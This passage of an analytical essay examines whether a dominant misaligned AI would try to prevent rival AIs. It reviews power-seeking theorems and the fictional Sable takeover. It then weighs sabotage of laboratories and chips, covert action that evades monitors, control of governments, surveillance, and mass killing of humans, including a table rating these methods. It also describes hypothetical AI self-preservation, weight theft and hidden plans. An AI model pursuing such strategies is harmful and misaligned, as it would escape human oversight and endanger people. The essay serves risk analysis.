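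Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, hoarding resources would delay the milk. So Gallow asks whether Sia is more likely than chance to choose certain kinds of action, and finds only three such biases, towards actions that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires and that give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

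Each of these biases could favour either stopping a rival or leaving it alone. A world with one superintelligence may be more predictable than a world with two, but the outcome of attacking a laboratory is also hard to predict. Getting rid of other agents can reduce an AI's choices, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, credits Gallow with this point about disempowering humans, and it applies at least as well to a rival with skills that the AI lacks.

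Thorstad's own concern is how far an AI would go to gain power. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants permanent control of the world. The theorems might show that an AI has some reason to seek power, but the argument for catastrophe holds only if it would seek enough to disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that a state seeking power won't necessarily destroy its competitors, because it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

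Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. Suppose we replace the Off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the AI does things like count sheep. It can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. A sophisticated AI might not be tempted, because it would notice that all these states are much the same. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and we can't conclude that it would avoid being switched off just because Off is a single state. If it would be tempted, we could easily make it harmless by offering it a Dreamland. The tree with the rival has the same problem, since the answer changed when eight outcomes replaced two.

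Designers don't choose goals at random, either. Thorstad imagines an AI that could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most of these options are bad, but that tells us very little about what an AI with even moderate morals would do. This objection is weaker for a misaligned AI, whose designers have by definition failed, but they might have failed only narrowly. Training could produce an AI whose goal is wrong in ways that matter for humans but that is still reluctant to hurt them. A goal picked at random would almost never include that reluctance. How close misaligned goals are to random is an empirical question, and the further from random they are, the weaker the case that a misaligned AI would try to prevent rivals.

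Another criticism is that AIs may not maximise expected utility, which means scoring every outcome and choosing the action with the highest average score. The usual argument that they will is that anyone who doesn't can be exploited. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might pay a penny for each swap and keep swapping until the money runs out. Training should remove such weaknesses, the argument goes, so a very capable AI ought to behave as if it had consistent preferences. The philosopher Adam Bales has concluded that this argument fails. Bostrom similarly concedes that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker or simply refuses to bet.

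Bales's criticism weakens the theorems more than the claim about rivals. An AI doesn't need consistent preferences about everything to see that a rival would ruin something it cares about. Governments can see this about their enemies even though they don't maximise expected utility. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) also extends the earlier results beyond perfect optimisers to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

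### The special case of near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the most useful reply to Gallow and Thorstad. Tarsney drops the assumption that an AI collects rewards as it goes along, and lets it have any preferences over final outcomes. Tarsney defines a situation as giving an agent more power if it makes a wider range of "lotteries" available, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

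Real choices are seldom that clear, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can cover every pair and still predict what agents with unknown goals would tend to choose. Suppose an AI has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An AI that would be happy with any of three outcomes should take the first option and rule out the fourth, which makes success certain, while the second option would give it a 5/6 chance. An AI that wants only one outcome should take the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power in general, so we can't predict the choice without knowing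 something about the goal.

The difficulty mostly disappears when an AI could gain near-absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. An AI with a real chance of gaining such power will be tempted to try, unless it already expects to do very well or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world of many competing powers, where none can hope to gain that much power.

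This matters for rival prevention because the AI already has a decisive strategic advantage. Its situation is much closer to Tarsney's tempting case than to the ordinary world of competing powers that makes Gallow's examples persuasive.

Tarsney also suggests how wanting power could lead an agent to want others not to have it, which Turner and colleagues left unexplained. Agents don't always have to compete for power. If a group of friends is ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with anyone else's suggestion, then each of them has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. Two superintelligences with conflicting goals would be in that position, so an AI that wants near-absolute power can't leave a strong and stubborn rival free to interfere. Tarsney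 offers this as a plausible suggestion and leaves the formal work to others.

Even so, an AI might want absolute power without being willing to risk much to get it. Tarsney leaves open how likely an AI would be to try if it had a limited chance of success and a lot to lose by failing. An AI might also dislike the act of seizing power, apart from its consequences. If we knew nothing about the AI's goals, we would have to consider it just as likely to enjoy the act, but training might make the dislike much more common.

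### What else the argument needs

An AI that merely keeps its options open might do no more than avoid being switched off. At least three more things have to be true for it to deliberately stop other people from building AI.

An AI would have reason to prevent rivals only if it cared about what happens in the world over a long period. Bostrom's argument for survival depends on a goal that extends into the future, and the theorem about keeping options open applies only weakly to an impatient agent. An AI with a short-term goal, such as fetching milk, has no reason to think about a laboratory that might produce a rival next year. The goal also has to concern something a rival could affect. If an AI cares only about correctly answering the question in front of it, another superintelligence elsewhere does not interfere with its goal.

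The AI must also recognise the threat. In both formal models, it knows exactly how its world works and what each action will lead to. A real AI would have to work out that a particular training run, or the general state of human knowledge, could lead to a system with different goals that was strong enough to get in its way. It would also have to judge whether that system would fight, cooperate or give way. If it expected to gain more options than it lost by cooperating, it might not want to stop the other system even if it knew about it.

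Finally, the AI must have a way to stop the rival without endangering its own plans too much. Turner and colleagues expect very patient agents to stop us from deactivating them only "if physically possible", and Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that a dominant AI would take resources by force only if that option were available. A decisive strategic advantage makes it much more likely that the AI has a way to stop rivals, but an AI that could win a war against humanity might still be unable to find every laboratory or prevent new ones from starting.

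## How would it stop other laboratories and states from building one?

An AI laboratory needs skilled staff, money, chips, electricity, working software and a government that lets it operate. An AI that wanted to stop a laboratory could attack any of these. The best-known account of how it might do so is a fictional story told in three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The story of Sable

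In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable. Sable hides its plans, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and secretly runs that copy on 2,000 chips. It wants to become smarter, but like the AIs Salib described, it can't yet improve itself without changing its goals, so it can't just get ahead of its competitors that way.

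The AI's nearest potential rival is its maker's next model. Galvanic is about to release a smaller version of Sable called Sable-mini, and Sable breaks in and replaces the new model's weights with ones it designed. The public then adopts a model that works for Sable, and Sable spends two months gathering money and influence.

Three months after that, competing AIs become Sable's main concern. It corrupts other companies' training runs, stirs up scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chips during manufacture. But it can't reach some military laboratories, which keep their computers off the internet. The longer it waits, the more likely one of those laboratories is to produce a competitor.

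Sable then releases a plague, which weakens human control but leaves intact the power stations and factories that Sable still needs. The plague also hinders rival AI projects in ways that sabotage couldn't. AI researchers die in disproportionate numbers, because many attended a conference as the virus began to spread. The world devotes every AI chip to running Sable-mini, which designs the treatments, so none are left for training a rival.

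Sable takes three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory to learn how to improve itself without changing its goals. It has to hold off every competitor for that long, so delaying them by a few months would be of little use.

For most of the story, Sable is still on its way to a decisive strategic advantage. It isn't yet a dominant AI in the sense used so far, because it depends on human infrastructure and people could ruin its plans if they discovered it. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against a critical review, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares chose an AI that can't improve itself much to show that their argument doesn't need a sudden leap to vast superintelligence.

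### What the story assumes

Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as illustrations and predict only the ending. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from those they consider plausible.

The story assumes that one AI gets ahead of the rest. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, also on the website, argues that this is realistic, because ChatGPT had essentially no peers when it was released, even though other developers had similar systems. Small differences can have large effects. For example, if each neutron in a nuclear reaction produces 0.98 new ones on average, 100 neutrons dwindle to about 13 after a hundred rounds, but at 1.02 they grow to about 720.

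But other developers did catch up with ChatGPT, as the same page acknowledges. The example suggests that the leading AI would have a real but short lead, and an AI with a short lead has the most reason to hurry. The page adds that the outcome for humans would be much the same if several AIs carried out the plan together. That may be true, but it would change the story's account of rivals, since Sable would not need to sabotage AIs willing to join it.

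In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that Sable meets too little resistance. In the scenario, Galvanic does no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus argues that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories could block several of Sable's steps, and that cheap AI monitors could search a model's memories and messages for signs of malice. By then there might also be billions of capable AI agents, some of which could help people resist.

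Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. They are more open to the idea that the world might be better defended if the story started later. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests that governments could make DNA laboratories screen what they synthesise and greatly improve internet security.

Kraus's objection is strongest where Sable attacks its rivals. Sable has to sabotage several rich companies at once, and each employs engineers who investigate failed training runs. If one company traced a failure to an AI, the others would know what to look for.

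Sable's design matters less. The book gives it long-term memory, reasoning in numbers instead of words, and a mind that improves as it runs on more machines. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a video version of the story removed these features because its makers think more capable versions of existing models might be enough.

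### Sabotage, persuasion and force

Clark suggests in *Import AI 457* that a superintelligence might stop others from being built by using something like fast16, a malicious program about twenty years old that altered the results of high-precision engineering software. Fast16 spread through a facility's computers so that they would all give the same wrong answers, and comparing machines wouldn't reveal the error. Sabotage can last longer when the victim doesn't notice it. Clark also suggests that a superintelligence might care about "AI non-proliferation" as much as nuclear states care about nuclear non-proliferation.

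AI training runs are a plausible target for sabotage because they often disappoint for innocent reasons. Clark also describes an accidental flaw in Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The company Tilde Research found that Muon could leave more than a quarter of the neurons in some layers effectively dead by step 500. The models still worked, and in Tilde's test a corrected method lowered the final error only from 2.31 to 2.26, though it raised scores on a general-knowledge test by ten points. A hidden fault of that size would slow a competitor without stopping it, but one bad enough to ruin the model would invite an investigation.

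Driving people and money away from one company may also fail to reduce the total effort to build a rival. A researcher who leaves after a scandal can take the same knowledge to another laboratory, and investors can follow. To reduce that effort, an AI would have to draw people out of the field or into work that could never produce a rival.

Laws could restrict every company in a country at once. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that an enforceable treaty could put AI development in the hands of one international project and give its leaders a decisive advantage without open violence. If a misaligned AI were already running inside that project, the treaty would protect it from competitors. Its lobbying for limits on AI would be hard to spot, because many people want such limits for good reasons. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development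 amid slowdown calls*, report that Amodei urged the industry in September 2026 to improve its models more slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips. Such a treaty could prevent the first misaligned superintelligence, but one that already existed and gained control of the monitoring would know where a rival could be trained.

How much force the AI would use depends on whether it can reveal itself. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities from covert ones. A nuclear arsenal is public and can make others back down without being fired. A secret swarm of drones is useful only while the government doesn't know about it, so its owner can benefit only by using it. An AI with an acknowledged decisive advantage could order laboratories to close and might seldom have to attack one. An AI in hiding can't make threats, but it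 might be able to pass off its sabotage as a government's, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage one another's attempts at AI dominance.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also proposes a stricter definition than Bostrom's. An actor has the advantage only if it can halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and might plausibly be willing to do so. Sable doesn't meet that standard while the military laboratories remain beyond its reach.

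### Who controls the chips?

Frontier models need enormous numbers of chips, which are easier to find and count than ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, expresses this as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip:

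| Developer | Best estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little compute and rent most of what they use from cloud companies. An AI that took over the systems of the five largest owners could deny most of the world's AI compute to everyone else.

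Advanced chip-making is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia, Google and AMD, and relies on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The main exception is Huawei, which has its chips made in China. Stopping production at TSMC would disrupt the chip supply of nearly every leading developer.

Cutting off the supply of new chips would mostly stop rivals from expanding their computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 H100 equivalents to 1.7 million during 2025, so more than three-quarters of it was added that year. But the chips already in use would keep working, and the AI would probably want new chips for itself.

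A superintelligence that watched only the leading developers would miss much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. Those five used about 6 million H100 equivalents, so at least another 6 million were probably elsewhere. Epoch AI writes that 1 million is enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The compute elsewhere could therefore support well over a hundred such runs, if people could gather it in suitable clusters. GPT-4 is far too weak to threaten a superintelligence, but better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach any given level of capability.

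### A few giant sites or many small projects

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that governments monitoring AI projects could fairly easily detect one that needs large and expensive facilities. A project that needs only a personal computer would be much harder to detect, and some theoretical work needs only pen and paper. Even then, Bostrom thought, a government could identify most of the capable people with a long-standing interest in the field.

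Frontier AI development has since become easier to monitor. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's computing fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. An AI that wanted to stop rivals of this size would easily find them.

The number of projects matters as much as how visible they are. Suppose an AI tries to stop several projects, each of which would otherwise succeed, and its chance of stopping each one is independent of the others. If it stops any given project with probability q, at least one of n projects gets through with probability 1 − qⁿ. With invented values for q, the results are:

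| Chance of stopping each project | At least one of 5 gets through | At least one of 50 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5% |

A method that works well against five giant laboratories would almost certainly fail against fifty projects of equal promise. Most small projects would fail anyway, which helps the AI. If only one in ten of the fifty would have succeeded, the chance that one gets through at the 95% level drops from 92% to about 22%. The AI would also do better than the table shows if it could affect all the projects at once, for instance through a flaw in the chips they share, and worse if the projects all learned of the same defence.

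Slowing a rival is much easier than stopping it. If a competitor needs four more months to finish its AI and sabotage halves its speed, it needs eight. That delay would be long enough for an AI that needed six months to secure its position, but one that needed three years, as Sable does, would have to cut the competitor's speed to a ninth and do the same to every other competitor that was equally close.

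An AI that never reaches a secure position has to keep every rival from succeeding for as long as it has plans. Even a 5% chance each year that a rival succeeds becomes a 64% chance over twenty years. Delaying rivals therefore mainly helps an AI that can use the time to outgrow them or to gain a form of control that doesn't depend on continual sabotage.

### Does faster research widen the gap?

How much time an AI would need to gain depends on how far behind its rivals are. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough measure. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), notes that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives more recent figures, based on the dates when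 models reached similar scores. In early December 2026, the lag was 93 days for the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

The gap looks larger on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute estimates the lag at four to seven months and falling.

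All these figures compare models that people outside the companies can use. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the leading developers have stronger models they haven't released, so their real lead over open-weight models is probably longer. Their lead over one another may be much shorter.

AI is now speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks on the work and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025,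 though they wouldn't be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

When AI progress speeds up, a lead of the same length becomes a larger gap in capability. If a leader and a follower both double their speed and the follower stays four months behind, the gap equals eight months of progress at the old rate. If only the leader speeds up, the lead also grows longer.

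METR's figures don't settle which of these is happening. Its main benchmark index shows an acceleration of 1.9 times for Anthropic's own models but only 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. The difference could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

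AI Impacts describes how a leading project could extend its lead without producing more innovations than everyone else combined. In its model, each project can publish an innovation or keep it secret, and everyone can use the published ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month the leader keeps ten innovations secret, the runner-up keeps nine, and the rest of the world publishes a hundred. The published ones help both projects equally, so the leader gains one innovation a month on the runner-up, although it produces less than a tenth of the total. If AI speeds up both projects tenfold, the leader gains ten a month. Leaks, spying and products that competitors can copy reduce the lead.

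METR's assessment contains a real example of a developer hoarding information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently expects its methods would help others catch up.

AI can also help the followers, because many of them can use the same models to do research. Clark describes an experiment in which the company Prime Intellect had coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic try to train a small language model in fewer steps. The agents made about 10,000 attempts and set new records in every session. They used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which a small company could easily afford. But the agents, which ran on models that newer ones have since replaced, struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to build on, so AI of that kind helps followers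 most when other people publish their methods.

The leading company is more likely to extend its lead if the best methods and AI researchers stay inside it. A misaligned AI there would have less need to sabotage other developers. If methods and models spread, it would have more rivals to stop and less time to do so.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither the developer nor an AI can recall them, because people keep copies on their own machines, some of which are offline. If sabotage ruined a laboratory's latest training run, its staff could start again from a downloaded model and train it further, which might give it different goals.

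Even so, a published model is only part of what people would need to build a rival. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Without that recipe, others can run and modify the model but can't easily reproduce it from scratch. Some releases are more complete, including one from a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code.

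The open models are also gaining on closed ones by one measure. Mozilla estimates that the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, the current lag of about 4.4 months would disappear in roughly a year. Epoch AI's index, which covers more kinds of ability, doesn't show the gap narrowing.

An AI might try to have open weights banned by law, though Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. It could also do to the public what Sable did to Galvanic's customers, by releasing an attractive free model of its own design for others to build on. Neither measure would affect the copies people had already downloaded or the methods thousands of researchers had already learned.

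## Would it have to disempower or kill humans as possible builders?

Even if a dominant AI got every open model banned and sabotaged every leading laboratory, thousands of people would still know how to train another AI. The dominant AI could kill them, but it could also take away their chips, watch them or persuade them not to try. Many people who expect a misaligned AI to cause human extinction do so for reasons that have little to do with rivals.

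### Three reasons to destroy humanity

An AI's industry might kill people without the AI intending it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of industrial growth that boils the oceans. Soares, the president of MIRI, said in Clearer Thinking's interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued that an AI might also strip the Earth of resources that people need to live.

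Finally, an AI might see people as a threat because they could build a rival to it. Soares argues that getting rid of them would probably be easier for the AI than securing all its infrastructure against whatever they built next. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue similarly that eliminating humanity would guarantee an AI's safety from humans, although they are thinking mainly of people switching it off.

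The threat that humans will build a rival AI depends on what they are able to do, unlike the harm they might suffer as a side effect of the superintelligence's other projects. If everyone lost the ability to build AI, the threat would disappear, but those projects might still boil the oceans. The threat also varies from person to person. A farmer and a chip engineer are equally in the way of a solar farm that covers their town, but the engineer is far more likely to help build a rival.

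Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risks of misaligned AI, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. It attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion and about 4 to AIs that actively want to kill people. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, it puts the chance that AIs wipe out humanity to win or keep power at 5%.

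That last figure also covers killing people to win the original fight, so on these guesses fear of human builders adds at most about 4 points to the risk of extinction. That fear could still cause many deaths, since Redwood Research expects the struggle for power to kill about a quarter of people on average, even if industry does not kill them.

### Five ways to stop people from building a rival

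The table compares five ways for an AI to deal with human builders, and its ratings are rough judgements:

| Method | What it costs the AI | How surely it prevents a rival | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing nearly everyone | Human labour and allies, and perhaps everything if the attack fails | Almost certainly, if it works | No |
| Destroying chip-making | Its own supply, unless it has other factories | Poorly at first, better as old chips wear out | Yes, but it could take decades |
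| Watching all compute | Monitoring that can never stop | Very well, if it finds every hidden site | Yes, if the monitoring lapses |
| Controlling governments | Little, while officials cooperate | Fairly well, until one state defies it | Yes, by revolt |
| Persuading people | Very little | Poorly, since a few dissenters might be enough | Yes, people change their minds |

Killing humans looks like the AI's safest choice if we consider only certainty. To prevent a rival, it wouldn't need to kill everyone, because a few thousand survivors on remote islands could not make advanced chips. The usual objection is that killing everyone is extremely hard. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament who called this perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI. The objection casts doubt on extinction, but it doesn't show that mass killing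 would fail to stop a rival.

Killing is also the only method in the table that the AI can't reverse. Once people are dead, the AI can't use their skills, trade with them, or collect whatever anyone else might have paid to keep them alive. Redwood Research takes seriously the possibility that the AI will one day meet aliens who would pay for this. An AI that values being able to change course therefore has some reason to try a reversible method first, since it could still kill people later, provided that it can control them in the meantime.

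To prevent a rival by persuasion alone, an AI would need to convince nearly every group that could build one, whereas winning an election would take only half the voters. Persuasion would work better for gaining political control. A government that the AI had won over could send its police to close laboratories, so the AI wouldn't need robots.

Soares doubts that surveillance would be easier than killing, because clever people would keep trying to get around it. The reply is that a superintelligence could assign several AIs to watch each person. These AIs would think much faster than the people they watched and never sleep, and they would use little energy compared with everything else the superintelligence was doing.

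Even very good surveillance might fail eventually, but a failure in the distant future would probably do the AI less harm. If people escaped its notice in its second year, they might build a rival that could catch up. By its ten-thousandth year, the AI might control most of the solar system, while a new rival would start with only a small number of chips. This argument again assumes that attack isn't much easier than defence.

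Every one of the five methods except persuasion takes away people's power to decide what happens to the world's chips. The threat of a rival therefore gives an AI a strong reason to disempower humans in at least this respect, and a weaker reason to kill them.

### The AI would need people at first

Yudkowsky once wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts replies that if that happened, the AI probably would not survive either. Power stations need people to run them and to make spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and the engineers who make them have a lot of unwritten knowledge that other organisations have struggled to copy.

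A superintelligence might work out how to do all this itself, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of that without trying. Even people, who already have capable hands, need a long time to learn these jobs. An AI that practised making chips or running a power grid would also be much easier to catch than one that only lied about its goals. It could try to persuade or force the necessary workers to help, but it would need a great many of them, in several countries.

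One reader objected that AI Impacts hadn't tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so had missed some obvious partial solutions. For example, suppose the AI makes no new chips and a sixth of the remaining stock fails every year, for an average life of about six years. After fifteen years, 6.5% of the chips would still work. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had at least 12 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so about 780,000 would be left, twice what OpenAI was using at the start of that year. An AI that could manage with a shrinking fleet would have many years to learn to make chips.

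Electricity is a more urgent problem, because an unattended grid would fail long before the chips did. The AI would need at least a few power stations that it could run and repair with robots. That is much less than a whole industrial economy, but the AI would still have to build and test this system before it killed the people who do the work now.

An early attack might also fail, and the survivors would probably shut down every data centre they could reach. Redwood Research points out that an AI might do better to kill fewer people so it could keep human allies while it was still gaining power.

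Fear of rivals seems most likely to lead to mass killing when robots can do the essential work but a new AI could still catch up. An AI that still depends on people would endanger itself by killing them, and one that is far ahead of anything they could build has little need to. How long the dangerous period lasts depends on whether the AI replaces human workers before or after it has built up a safe lead. If the lead comes first, there may be no such period.

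### How cheap would it be to keep people alive?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, has argued against Soares that an AI would gain very little by killing everyone. He guesses the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually use. Even a slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

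Redwood Research reaches a similar figure by estimating how much the AI would have to slow down. Keeping people alive would probably delay its industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Redwood Research thinks the delay would probably lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might use about a trillionth of those resources.

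Redwood Research thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people. It might care about them slightly, or expect someone else to reward it. Redwood also thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, since the AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay or might never get round to such a minor task. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough to protect most people from industrial growth. A commenter on the post puts the chance that the AI would care at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 15% in the same calculation gives 12%.

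Soares thinks it's moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans. But he expects such an AI to replace us with whatever version of them it liked best, in which case its caring wouldn't save anyone alive today.

These estimates mostly cover the resources people would use, but people who could build a rival also pose a risk. In the simple model used earlier, a rival left the AI with 40% of its goal, so each percentage point of risk that humans build one reduces what the AI can expect to achieve by 0.6% of its goal. If the resources needed to keep people alive are worth a billionth of the goal, the expected loss from a rival exceeds the value of those resources once the chance of a rival is above about 1.7 in a billion. At a chance of one in a million, the expected loss is 600 times the value of the resources.

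So sparing people would sacrifice as little as Christiano suggests only if the AI could control them almost perfectly. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could do this with much less than a trillionth of its resources and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. If he is wrong, the AI would have to care about people more than slightly to spare them. Redwood Research gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would value keeping people alive at more than a thousandth of its resources. In the same model, valuing them that much would outweigh a risk of up to about one in 600.

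Competition between AIs could make an AI much less willing to spare humans. If sparing them delayed it by a month, that would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals, but the delay could lose it a war against an equal. Christiano thinks the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover is that AIs fighting one another grab resources from people or develop too fast for people to survive. An AI that had already prevented all rivals would not face this pressure, so it would give up less by keeping humans alive, though they would have no second AI to turn to.

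### Would a deal between humans and an AI hold?

People might try to make peace with the AI instead. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein use game theory to ask when this could work. They begin with a company that owns a misaligned AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40%. The company would prefer a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law lets it delete the old one. The company and the AI are therefore in conflict partly because humans can build a rival.

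In their model, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. It should attack in either case, and so should the humans. Each side ends up with 1,000 when each could have had 3,000. Any other payoffs in the same order give the same result.

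A pact not to destroy each other wouldn't help, because a breach would leave nobody to sue. Giving the AI a legal right not to be deleted works only for some payoffs. To make obedience worthwhile for the AI, people would have to give up more than 1,000 of what they gain at its expense. They would also have to keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. They can do both if they start with a gain of 5,000, but not if they start with 3,999.

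Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then give people a cure for a disease in return for computing power, and both sides could expect many more such trades, which a war would end. If the trades are valuable enough, neither side wants to attack as long as it expects the other to keep the peace. A side that expects an attack should still strike first, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

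This model is meant for AIs of roughly human power. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation breaks down if an AI can defeat people with almost no loss to itself and has no use for their work. They think few AIs would be that strong. Even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave some jobs to them so that it could spend its time on more valuable ones. That would stop making sense if people used up something the AI was short of, such as energy.

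An AI can benefit from human workers and still close every AI laboratory. It could buy what people make, pay them well and forbid them to own advanced chips. The gains from trade give it a reason not to kill people, but they do little to protect people's freedom to build a rival.

Bengio and colleagues are more pessimistic about any deal. They expect a self-preserving AI to keep an agreement only until it can take over. Two nuclear powers can live in peace because each could destroy the other, and a predator depends on some of its prey surviving. An AI that does everything people do might be more like an invasive species, which needs nothing from the native species it displaces. If Bengio and colleagues are right, a deal could protect people while an AI was gaining power but would fail once it was dominant, which is when the argument about rivals applies.

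Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could keep some power to hurt the AI, for instance with an automatic system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This might harm the AI a great deal and people fairly little. But it would also make it much harder for people to build a rival AI, which weakens the threat. An AI that already had its own chip factories, out of the system's reach, might want people to trigger it.

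### Could humans promise not to build a rival?

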